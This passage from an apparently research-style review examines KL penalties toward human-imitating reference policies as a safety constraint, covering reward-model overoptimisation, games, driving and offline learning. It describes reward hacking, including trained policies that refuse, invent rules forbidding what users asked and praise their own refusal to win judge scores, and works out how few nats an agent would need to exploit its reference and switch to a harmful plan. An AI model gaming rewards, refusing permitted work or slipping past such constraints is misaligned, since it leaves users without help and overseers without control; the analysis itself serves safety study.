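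In these experiments, the KL penalty made training settle earlier but did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues compare the effect to stopping training early. The penalised agents also had higher proxy scores at the same distance, so the gap between apparent and real quality was larger. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

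They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar gold score, so the same KL divergence can reflect different amounts of optimisation. They warned that a very small but well-aimed change to a policy could substantially alter its behaviour within a small KL budget, as happened with the silent teacher two years later.

However, Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to the proxy failing on text unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. This would happen even if the reference policy were a perfect copy of the human, so the curves support blaming the reward at least as strongly as they support the idea that an agent can exploit the predictor.

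### What newer models changed

The general pattern also appears with larger models and judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the 120-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They trained Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave scores without reasoning first, using no KL penalty and then four strengths of penalty from 0.001 to 0.1. The gold judge's scores showed similar reward hacking at every strength. The strongest penalty was fairly weak, so this doesn't rule out that a much stronger one would have helped, with some loss of reward.

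Preference models still have the same problem. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score rose continuously, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. Their remedy changes the reward rather than the reference. A language model periodically reads the agent's outputs and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. This allowed longer training and improved the benchmark results.

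Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true reward of a response is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and that the reference policy chooses without regard to it. If an agent has a budget of K nats and the proxy learned from M comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

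σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt.

The proof gives two upper bounds on the gain. The first uses an inequality relating averages to KL divergence, which limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Setting t = √(2K)/σ minimizes this limit, giving σ√(2K). The second uses the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the agent has no useful information about the rest. It can therefore do no better than the best suitable response among those 2M, and the maximum of N normal draws is at most about σ√(2 ln N) above average.

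With 300,000 comparisons, the data can support a divergence budget of about 13.3 nats if every response suits every prompt, or 8.7 nats if 1% of them do. Beyond that, more divergence brings no guaranteed gain in quality and risks overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested how peak quality depends on the number of comparisons, M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. In their main experiment, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, log M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57.1%. Quality clearly grows very slowly with data, but these results hardly distinguish √(log M) from log M. The experiments also used best-of-n and reweighted samples instead of reinforcement learning, and 8,192 draws correspond to only about 8 nats.

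This gives developers a reason to keep budgets small, but that reason doesn't depend on whether the reference predicts people correctly. The reward data might justify a budget of 13.3 nats, which is almost enough for the 20-bit switch in the office example, which requires 13.9. A developer could choose the right budget for the reward and still leave the agent room to exploit the reference.

A policy's quality can depend on how training reached it as well as on its distance from the reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that, at the exact optimum, resetting the reference k times is equivalent to dividing the penalty strength by k, because each round multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r/β). In experiments, resetting the reference and weakening the penalty matched in proxy reward, but resetting gave a significantly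 higher true reward.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies tasks with an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers, and reports a case where the penalty did harm. Training alone had reduced the share of hacks by about 10 percentage points. Raising the penalty strength to 0.3 cancelled this improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty had pulled the policy back to the reference's mixture of correct answers and hacks, as one would expect from Moya and colleagues' result. The penalty helps only if that mixture is better than the one training would otherwise produce.

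### Simple routines

The exploit works only if the reference model favours simple behaviour when the context is unfamiliar. Cohen and colleagues cite talks by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in support of the general preference for simplicity described earlier. That preference does not determine which simple behaviours a language model would predict as likely for a teacher or an office worker.

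Most of the recent evidence is about what optimisation finds, and it often finds simple routines. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the policies trained against reasoning judges learned a formula that worked on almost any request. They refused, invented a usage rule that forbade exactly what the user had asked for, and added a note praising the refusal. This earned high scores from the gold judge and won about 90% of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. Baldo and colleagues found that, without their penalties, patterns that a reward model encouraged came to appear in most responses, and even in the trained model's written reasoning, which the reward model did not score directly.

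*Wrong the Same Way* connects this to shared weights. When one policy handled all the prompts, the final share of hacks ranged from 5.1% to 100%, depending on the task setup. When each prompt had its own policy, the share stayed below its starting value throughout. If the same wrong answer works for many prompts, they can all reinforce it at once in a shared policy, which favours one general rule over many particular ones.

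A tight KL budget may strengthen this tendency. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined direct preference optimisation and similar methods. It found the same rise and fall in quality, which the reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted well. Smaller models, and models with smaller KL budgets, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The reliance on simple features fits the claim that an agent with a small KL budget will look for simple changes that use little of it. But people also make their answers longer, so this change departs much less from human behaviour than the silent teacher does.

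None of these experiments measured how much probability the reference gave to the routine before training. Liu and colleagues trained their successful policies without a KL penalty, which might have been very large for the invented refusals. The Mixtral experiment remains the most direct evidence because the agent's routine had to fit within a fixed KL budget.

### Unseen triggers

The theorem also requires the reference to give some weight to switching models. Language models can certainly represent rules of this kind. Researchers have trained models with backdoors, which make them behave normally until a chosen phrase appears and differently afterwards. But these models learn the switch from examples, and the theorem's setting includes no such examples.

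A language model's training data includes many people whose behaviour changes without warning in the earlier text. Characters in fiction turn out to be villains, employees quit, and spammers take over accounts. A model that gave sudden changes no probability would predict such documents badly, so a language model probably gives some probability to a sudden change in an office worker too. It is much less clear whether it gives a usable probability to the worker becoming a competent reward maximiser, because few documents describe one in enough detail to predict its next action.

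The difference would show in how the divergence accumulates. Suppose a predictor gives each strange action a probability of one in a million and doesn't adjust its predictions after seeing one. Forty strange actions then add 553 nats. Under something like the 20-bit switching model of the office worker, the total would be only about 14 nats. Mixtral's predictions adapted in this way to silence, but almost any predictor that can recognise repetition would do the same. A planner that responds to each new situation doesn't repeat itself, so the predictor would have to infer the planner's goal to predict its choices.

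### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would need a demonstrator whose probabilities the researchers know exactly. They could write a program that simulates many office workers, each with ordinary habits and reactions to events such as a new manager or a broken printer, and train a language model on the records. They would leave certain events out of the training data and make sure no simulated worker pursues the proxy reward. The true probability of reward-maximising behaviour would then be zero, and any probability the model gave it would be a prediction error.

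The first stage needs no reinforcement learning. After one of the missing events, the researchers would feed the model a sequence of actions and add up −ln of the probability it gives to each one. They would do this for three kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour after the new event | If the model can switch to predicting an optimiser | If it can only recognise patterns |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed routine, such as silence | The cost levels off | The cost levels off |
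| A planner that maximises the proxy reward | The cost levels off | The cost grows with every action |
| An equally complicated planner with an arbitrary goal | The cost levels off at a higher value | The cost grows with every action |

The second row tests whether the reference leaves room for the exploit. Comparing it with the third tests the premise the Mixtral experiment left out, that maximising reward is simpler to describe than other behaviour of similar difficulty. The researchers should repeat the measurements with larger models and perhaps a thousand times as much data. If the KL divergence required for the second behaviour rises by only a few nats, more data will not restore the constraint. If it rises by hundreds, ordinary training might make a KL budget safe against this particular failure.

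In the second stage, they would train all the weights of capable agents, using either the learned model or the exact program as the reference, with the same KL budget and at least ten runs per setting. Harm that appears with both references comes from the reward or the weakness of KL budgets, while harm that appears only with the learned model comes from the predictor. Some runs should include a missing event halfway through to test whether agents save their budget for it.

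Researchers could do an easier check by running the silent-teacher experiment on an existing language model with a public training set and counting how often such conversations appear in the training data. If they found none in about 66,000 comparable transcripts, they could say with 95% confidence that the true frequency is below one in 22,026. That would be enough to support Cohen and colleagues' inference for an agent that was silent every time. For an agent that used the full 20 nats to be silent every time, the same check would require about 1.5 billion transcripts.

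## How imitation constraints fare in games, driving and logged data

Researchers in games, driving and robotics also keep their agents close to policies learned from people, and they can count the resulting wins, collisions and completed tasks. They mostly want agents that cooperate with people or learn faster. Few test whether this constraint would restrain an agent with a badly wrong reward, so their successes are only partial evidence about safety.

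### Diplomacy, chess and Go

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory, and a player can hardly win without help from others. In the no-press version, players cannot talk, so they signal only through their moves. An agent that learns by playing copies of itself may settle on conventions that no human shares. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of DORA, an earlier agent that was superhuman in a two-player version but played the full game poorly with anyone other than itself.

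Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL, which looks ahead before each move but penalises plans that stray from human play. They first train one network to imitate human moves and another to estimate how good a position is. On each turn, the search samples up to 30 likely actions for every player from the imitation network. It then simulates many rounds in which each player picks an action, sees what the others picked, and updates the average value Q(a) of its own options. Over these rounds, each player's policy approaches

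π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Q(a)/λ ),

where τ is the imitation of human play. This is the closed form of the penalised objective, with τ as the reference policy and λ as the penalty strength. The search needs many rounds because the value of each action depends on what the other players do, and they are all adjusting at once.

Scores in Diplomacy run from 0 to 1. If one action should score one percentage point more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by about 10% at λ = 0.1 and is multiplied by about 22,000 at λ = 0.001. Jacob and colleagues prove that the divergence from the reference at each move is at most the largest possible reward divided by λ, which is 10 nats at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at λ = 0.001. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing at the looser setting. The sample of 30 actions is a firmer limit, since the agent cannot choose a move outside it.

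With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders as accurately as plain imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it beat unregularised search by about 5% on score and about 6% on predicting humans. For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a standard look-ahead method that already contains an implicit KL penalty. This raised accuracy from 53.2% to 54.3% in predicting chess players rated 1900–1999, and from 57.8% to 58.5% in predicting professional Go players. The regularised agents also won more than 85% of games against the imitation network alone. In chess, accuracy improved more for stronger players, probably because they plan further ahead and an imitation network captures only part of their planning.

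Bakhtin and colleagues extended piKL from single moves to all of training. In their self-play games, each simulated player draws its λ at random, so the agent trains against both close imitators of humans and players that pursue a higher score. They entered two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, along with DORA and another agent, BRBot. Each game had one agent and six humans, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was.

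| Agent | How it trained | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards human play | 27% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull | 26% ± 4 |
| BRBot | Maximised its score against a fixed imitation of humans | 23% ± 4 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3 |

Seven equal players would each average 14.3%. Among those who played at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third on a rating that adjusts for opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error (one standard error) are too wide to prove that Diplodocus beats the best humans or even BRBot. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

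BRBot is a mild case of an agent exploiting a predictive model of humans, though the model supplied its opponents rather than its constraint. Bakhtin and colleagues think such an agent overfits to the imitation model, which makes bad mistakes more often than people do. They also retrained an agent that started from human imitation but had no penalty afterwards for departing from it, and it drifted away from human play as training went on.

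These games are the best evidence that the constraint can work. An agent searched hard for reward, became at least as strong as expert players, and still played in a way people recognised. But the reward was the game's real score, so it had no flaw to exploit. Human-likeness was measured by how often the agent's most probable move matched the human's in positions from human games, and this measure does not detect rare behaviour. An agent that made a move no human would make, once in every 1,000 turns, could have the same accuracy as one that never did.

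### Driving when the demonstrations run out

Most driving is routine, so recordings of human drivers contain few emergencies. A policy that imitates these drivers can look accurate and still crash. *ReCogDrive* (2025) reports that after imitation training, its planner closely matched expert paths but often collided or left the drivable area.

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy at Waymo, the self-driving car company, on more than 100,000 miles of human driving. It maximises

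E[ total reward ] + λ · E_data[ ln π(a|s) ],

where the second average covers only the situations s and actions a in the recordings. The reward penalises coming too close to other vehicles or to the edge of the road. In familiar situations both terms guide the policy. In a situation unlike anything recorded, the imitation term has little to contribute, and the policy relies mainly on the reward.

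On the hardest 1% of test scenarios, this policy had over 38% fewer failures (collisions or leaving the road) than imitation alone. It also did about 40% better than reinforcement learning alone, which produced swerving and abrupt acceleration. The method works because the reward covers crashes and road edges, which matter most in an emergency. Someone worried about a flawed reward would want the constraint to be tightest in unfamiliar situations, whereas this method loosens it there.

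In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) applied the penalty wherever the agent went, including places the human drivers never reached. They trained reference policies on 10 minutes to 30 hours of human driving, then let the agent practise against copies of itself for the equivalent of about 63 years. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. They tested it on 10,000 new scenarios in which the other road users followed their recorded paths.

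| Agent | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Arrived safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |
| Self-play, no reference | none | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with a reference | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with a reference | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with a reference | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |

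With 30 minutes of human data, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds, but the agent left the road more than twice as often, so the share of safe arrivals barely changed. The remaining collisions were much milder. In a comparison of severity, the number with a change in speed above 15 miles per hour, where serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from about 50 to about one. On a benchmark of realistic driving, 30 minutes of data raised the score from 0.680 to 0.725, and more data did not raise it further. The imitation policy scored 0.755.

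The reward in this experiment also has a small flaw, which the reference policy partly corrected. The training method discounts later rewards, so the agent gets the most reward by arriving as early as possible, which isn't how people drive. The agent finished in 38 steps on average without a reference policy and 64 with one. With the reference, it also kept greater distances and gave way at junctions more often.

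The reference policies themselves drove poorly. The one trained on 30 minutes of data arrived safely in 37% of scenarios on its own, while the agent constrained to stay close to it did so in 96.8%. The agent had clearly learned to depart from its reference when the reward favoured doing so. This is useful if the reward penalises crashes appropriately, but an agent with a harmful reward could depart from its reference in the same way.

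The direction of the penalty adds to this freedom. Cornelisse and colleagues penalise KL(reference || agent), whereas the safety constraint limits KL(agent || reference). Their penalty encourages the agent to keep doing what people often do, but only the safety constraint rules out actions to which the reference gives zero probability. Jacob and colleagues used both directions and found that the choice mattered little for strength and resemblance to human play, which were their goals, but it would matter a great deal for ruling out a disaster.

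Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the agent in the 200 most difficult interactive scenarios, where the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Some of these collisions were almost unavoidable, because the recorded vehicles cannot react and may cut into the agent's lane. The tests also don't establish how the agent would drive on a real road.

### Weak references and wrong rewards

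A poor reference policy was good enough for Cornelisse and colleagues because their reward already described most of what they wanted. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) studied the harder case, in which the reward is misleading. They used simulators of traffic, insulin treatment and a pandemic, and a tomato-watering grid world. They cloned the reference policies for traffic and insulin control from only a few demonstrations.

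They tried Laidlaw and colleagues' best divergence penalties, including those that compare the states two policies reach. They concluded that the reference policies were too weak for any of these penalties to work well. A penalty tight enough to stop the agent from pursuing the flawed reward also keeps it close to the reference policy's poor behaviour.

Their alternative compares the agent with the reference. They train an agent on the flawed reward, show a judge pairs of episodes from the agent and the reference, and learn a correction to the reward from the judge's preferences. The correction mainly lowers the reward for behaviour the judge disliked. Over repeated rounds, this method matched or beat every alternative they tested, and it outperformed the reference policy in all four environments. It also worked with a randomly initialised reference. But the judgements came from the simulator's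 true reward, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work with people who overlook harm.

The two sets of results are consistent. Half an hour of demonstrations can teach driving customs to an agent whose reward already penalises crashes. When the reward favours harmful behaviour, avoiding harm depends on the reference, and a few demonstrations may not contain enough information about which actions to avoid.

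### Why agents trained on logs stay near the data

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed record of past decisions, without letting it try new actions. A hospital might do this with treatment records, since it can't experiment freely on patients. The agent estimates each action's value, the total reward that should follow it, and prefers actions with high estimates, but the estimates are guesses for actions missing from the record.

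Choosing the action with the highest estimated value turns random errors into systematic overestimates. Suppose 100 untried actions are all worth zero, and the errors in their estimated values are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will then be about 2.5. An ordinary agent would try that action and get less than expected, but an offline agent can't test its estimates. The error also spreads, because the estimated value of one action includes the estimated value of the best action after it. As Lu and colleagues note, offline methods therefore add imitation terms to avoid overestimating actions outside the data.

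The constraint in offline learning protects against mistakes about reward, while Cohen and colleagues worry about mistakes in predicting the human, which can make the constraint itself too weak. The main offline methods differ in how much they rely on an estimate of what the human would do.

The simplest approach fits a model of the behaviour policy, the policy that produced the log, and penalises the agent for diverging from that model. One such method, behaviour-regularised actor–critic (BRAC), uses the fitted model as its reference policy, so the agent can exploit any probability the model wrongly gives to an action.

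Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in 2019, limits which actions the agent may consider. The original version trains a model to generate actions like those in the data, adjusts them slightly and chooses the best. A later version, for problems with a short list of possible actions, drops every action whose estimated probability is below a set fraction of the most likely action's, then takes the highest-valued action that remains.

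Laroche and colleagues introduced safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) in the same year. This method counts how often each action appears in the log in a given situation. If an action appears fewer than some minimum number of times, the new policy gives it exactly the probability that the old policy, called the baseline, gave it. The new policy can redistribute only the remaining probability among the other actions. In problems with a limited number of states, this guarantees with high probability that the new policy is at most slightly worse than the baseline.

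Suppose that in 1,000 similar logged decisions, an office worker asked the manager 600 times, asked the deputy 390 times and sent an email unchecked 10 times. The agent estimates that sending the email unchecked is worth 1 and that the other actions are worth 0.

| Method | Probability of sending unchecked |
|---|---|
| KL penalty with β = 0.1 | 99.6% |
| BCQ, dropping actions below 30% of the most likely one's probability | 0 |
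| SPIBB, copying the baseline for actions seen fewer than 50 times | 1% |

The methods also differ when something new happens, such as the manager's first out-of-office reply. BCQ would exclude an action with an estimated probability of one in a million if some other action is much more likely. But if the model is so uncertain that it assigns 1% to each of 100 actions, they all pass the test and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. SPIBB has no data on the new situation, so it copies the baseline and stops optimising. If the baseline is a learned imitator, the agent just samples its actions from that imitator there, so it would very rarely follow a switching model.

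SPIBB therefore resembles the pessimistic imitator, except that it copies the baseline where the imitator would ask for help. It is hard to decide which situations SPIBB should count as the same. No two long conversations are identical, so a strict count would be zero almost everywhere and the agent would never improve on the baseline. Designers could group similar situations, but an optimiser might then benefit from reaching a new situation that the grouping rule treats as familiar.

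### When the reference is too sure of itself

Penalties such as BRAC's have a problem that looks like the reverse of the one Cohen and colleagues describe. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that neural networks fitted to demonstrations become more confident away from the data, where they should be less confident because they have no evidence about what the expert would do. The paper's reference policies predict a normal distribution over movements, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and σ₀ shrinks towards zero in unfamiliar states.

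If the agent's own policy has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its divergence from the reference is

KL(agent || reference) = ln(σ₀/σ) + ( σ² + (μ − μ₀)² ) / (2σ₀²) − ½.

Suppose the agent's standard deviation is 0.1, its mean differs from the reference's by 0.5, and the reference's standard deviation is σ₀. The divergence is 1.6 nats if σ₀ = 0.5, 12.5 nats if σ₀ = 0.1, and about 1,300 nats if σ₀ = 0.01. The gradient that pulls the agent back toward the reference grows in proportion to 1/σ₀², so a small σ₀ makes training unstable and forces the agent to copy a confident guess that may be bad.

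Rudner and colleagues confirmed this by keeping a reference's mean predictions fixed and changing only its variance. With smaller variances, the penalties and gradients became very large, and the agent learned less or collapsed. They then replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. With this reference, the agent copies the expert near the demonstrations and can explore elsewhere.

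The clearest test used a simulated robot hand that had to unlatch and open a door, with 25 demonstrations. All the references had the same mean predictions, and following those predictions alone succeeded about 80% of the time. When the uncertainty came from the Gaussian process, the trained agent succeeded nearly 100% of the time. When it came from neural networks, including ensembles, the agent succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse. Setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem. The ensemble result also matters for attempts to approximate a pessimistic imitator, because models that are all confident in an unfamiliar state may not disagree enough to trigger a request for help.

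A wider σ₀ helps the robot learn, but it would also help an agent exploit its reference. In the worked example, widening σ₀ from 0.01 to 0.5 cuts the penalty for the same movement from about 1,300 nats to 1.6, whether the movement opens the door or breaks it. An overconfident network restrains the agent more, but only by accident, and the behaviour it enforces may itself be unsafe. Better calibration removes that restraint, as one would expect from Cohen and colleagues' argument.

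The robot still incurs a larger penalty for its freedom than the agent in their theorem does. Its reference depends only on the current state, so a movement that adds 1.6 nats to the penalty adds about the same amount each time, and 1,000 such movements add about 1,600 nats. A language model's predictions also depend on the agent's earlier actions, so the penalty can nearly disappear after a few strange ones, as it did for the silent teacher. The driving references of Cornelisse and colleagues likewise predict from the current observation, so their experiment doesn't test this escape from the constraint either.

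| Method | What it imitates | What it constrains | Where demonstrations run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| piKL and Diplodocus (Jacob and colleagues; Bakhtin and colleagues) | Human players | KL(agent \|\| reference) at each move, among sampled moves | The network still predicts, but at low λ the estimated score outweighs it |
| Imitation plus reward (Lu and colleagues) | Recorded drivers | Probability of the recorded actions in recorded situations | The reward takes over |
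| Regularised self-play (Cornelisse and colleagues) | As little as 30 minutes of driving | KL(reference \|\| agent) wherever the agent goes | A weak reference still pulls on the agent, but the reward can outweigh it |
| KL penalty with a neural reference (Rudner and colleagues) | A few expert demonstrations | KL(agent \|\| reference) | Overconfident predictions bind the agent |
| KL penalty with a Gaussian process (Rudner and colleagues) | The same demonstrations | KL(agent \|\| reference) | The agent is free to explore |
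| BCQ | Logged behaviour | Which actions the agent may consider | The model's estimates determine which actions remain |
| SPIBB | The baseline policy | Probabilities of rarely seen actions | The agent copies the baseline |

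## How tight a constraint useful work allows

A KL budget has to be small enough to rule out harmful plans and large enough to allow useful work. KL divergence measures how far behaviour changes, whether the change is good or bad. A budget can therefore meet both requirements only if the useful changes are smaller, in nats, than the harmful ones.

### What a useful change costs

Suppose an imitator of the office worker writes n drafts of an email and a scoring program picks the best. If ties are negligible, the divergence of this best-of-n policy from the imitator is

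ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This follows from ranking each draft by u, the share of the imitator's drafts that score lower. A single draft's rank is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n drafts ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of the best draft's rank is n · uⁿ⁻¹. This is also the ratio of the best-of-n policy's probability to the imitator's. The average logarithm of this ratio over best-of-n drafts is ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u], where E[ln u] = −1/n.

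| Drafts | Divergence in nats | Average score of the best draft, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 4.9 |

The last column assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. Choosing the best of 1,000 drafts is a lot of selection, but it uses less than half of the 13.9 nats that the 20-bit switch requires.

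The KL divergence from the imitator is even smaller when the imitator often repeats the same answer. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) bounds it using the reference probability of the chosen answer. If the best answer to a question already has a probability of 50%, choosing the best of 1,000 attempts produces a divergence of at most about 0.69 nats.

An agent can make an outcome certain with a KL divergence of −ln p nats from the reference, where p is the outcome's probability under the reference. If the reference succeeds one time in 1,000, making success certain takes 6.9 nats.

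Some results that developers care about require only a small KL divergence from the base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition, the AIME 2024. By the earlier inequality for a two-way split, an improvement of this size requires an average divergence of at least 0.96 nats per question. The true minimum is higher if the base model almost never solves some of the questions, and actual training won't necessarily reach that minimum.

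R1-Zero also learned to write much longer solutions. *ARES* (2025) shows that a KL budget limits how much an agent can lengthen its reasoning, and that the limit depends on how often the reference produces long answers. Suppose the reference averages 1,000 tokens and the agent needs to average 10,000. If the reference's lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 300, this change requires a KL divergence of at least 450 nats. If the reference instead has the same chance of stopping at every token, very long answers are less rare and the minimum falls to 6.7 nats.

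### What long tasks do to the total

Developers often monitor divergence per token, but the total also depends on how long the agent runs. An average of 0.001 nats per token is much lower than the 0.08 nats that the larger Mixtral budget allowed, but it can add up to a larger total over a long enough run. DeepSeek let R1-Zero write up to 65,536 tokens per answer and gives its V4 models a context of one million tokens.

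| Length of episode | Total at 0.001 nats per token | Drafts for a best-of-n policy with the same total | Average per token that keeps the total to 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 0.26 nats | 2 to 3 | 0.08 |
| 65,536 tokens | 66 nats | about 10²⁹ | 0.0003 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 1,000 nats | over 10⁴³⁴ | 0.00002 |

An agent with a budget of 1,000 nats could use 1.4% of it to make the 20-bit switch and the rest for ordinary work. It would still average 0.001 nats per token over the episode.

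Capping the divergence at every token, to stop the agent from saving up, would delay the harm without preventing it. Suppose that, at each token, the reference has a one-in-a-trillion chance of taking the first step of a harmful plan. Its chance of taking that step at some point in a million tokens is then about one in a million. A cap of 0.001 nats per token lets the agent take the step with a probability of about 0.00006 at each token. The agent would wait about 17,000 tokens on average, and over a million tokens it would almost certainly take the step.

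A fixed total doesn't have this problem, but it limits how much useful work the agent can do. Suppose a project has many separate subtasks, and the reference succeeds at each one half the time. An agent that succeeds at all of them needs one bit, or 0.69 nats, per subtask. The number of nats needed for useful work therefore grows with the length of the project, while switching to a harmful policy uses nats only once.

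| Length of the harmful switch | Subtasks that cost as much as the switch | Budget that keeps the switch's probability below 1% | Subtasks that fit in that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 20 | 0.08 nats | 0 |
| 8,000 bits | 8,000 | 55 nats | 79 |

The first row leaves no usable budget. In the second row, which uses the earlier figure of 1,000 bytes for a more realistic switch, the agent could complete a moderate-sized project with the risk below 1%. So whether a budget can be both safe and useful depends heavily on how many bits a real predictor requires for a harmful switch, which nobody has measured.

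Dividing the project into episodes, each with a fresh budget, doesn't help by itself. With 1 nat per subtask, an agent could have a 9.5% chance of following a 20-bit switch in each subtask. If every subtask offered such an opportunity, the chance of at least one switch in 20 subtasks would be about 86%. Shorter episodes help if a person checks the work between them, or if the agent cannot do lasting damage within one.

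### What developers do with the penalty

The claim that all cutting-edge language models have a KL penalty towards a purely predictive model dates from 2024, and Cohen and colleagues kept it in their 2025 abstract. Published training recipes from 2025 and 2026 contradict it, because some omit the penalty and others apply it with a reference model that is no longer a pure predictor.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a penalty strength of 0.001. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each nat offsets a gain of 0.1 percentage points in accuracy. The 13.9-nat switch would be worth making if it raised the chance of passing the check by more than about 1.4 percentage points. This estimate ignores the way GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers. A penalty this weak can shape the style of the answers, but it would barely restrain an agent that had found a way to fool the checker.

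DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. Over 10,400 steps, it used 26 references, and only the first was the original predictive model. Each reset effectively weakens the penalty. If training reached the optimum in every round, the 26 rounds would be equivalent to a single penalty of about 0.00004. Real training wouldn't reach the optimum within 400 steps, so the resets probably weakened the penalty less than this.

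R1 started from a model fine-tuned on examples of reasoning. According to Lambert, these examples came from an earlier checkpoint of R1-Zero and were heavily filtered. The starting model had therefore learned, in part, to predict the output of another reinforcement learning agent. Even an exact copy of that agent would lack the safety that Cohen and colleagues assume a human demonstrator has.

The later *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps a KL penalty but varies its strength by subject. DeepSeek found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics. It also corrected its estimate of the divergence, because the old one could give some tokens unlimited weight and make training unstable. Both decisions concern performance and stability, which need a much looser penalty than protection against a disaster would.

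*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move far from the initial model anyway, so the restriction is "not necessary". This is a good reason to expect the penalty to interfere with training, but it doesn't show that the movement is safe. *DAPO* deals with reward hacking separately, by replacing the learned reward model with a check of the final answer and by rewriting mathematics problems so that the answers are whole numbers. The resulting model reached 50% on the AIME, compared with 30% for the team's first GRPO run. We can't tell from the published breakdown of that improvement how much removing the penalty contributed, because it isn't listed separately.

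Other teams also dropped the penalty, for various reasons. *UloRL* (2025) follows *DAPO* in removing it for training on very long outputs. *Planner-R1* (2025) leaves it out when training agents that make plans over many steps, where divergence has the most time to build up. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits it because two graphics processors did not have enough memory to hold both the agent and a reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that the penalty slows training. It reports that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams abandoned the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, and warns that doing the same with a learned reward model or a language-model judge risks reward hacking.

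The penalty is also useful for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without it, the objective depends only on expected reward. Every policy that always passes the check then scores equally well, including one that has forgotten most of what the base model knew. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a KL term when the reward came only at the end of a task. That term penalized divergence from the policy that had generated the latest batch of data, because the models were trained from scratch and had no separate reference.

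Training recipes with no fixed reference commonly limit each update, but not the total change. *DAPO* removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28% in one round. If training pushed in the same direction every round, a one-in-a-million token could become almost certain in about 56 rounds. DeepSeek's setting for R1 allows an 11-fold increase per round, so the same change would take six rounds.

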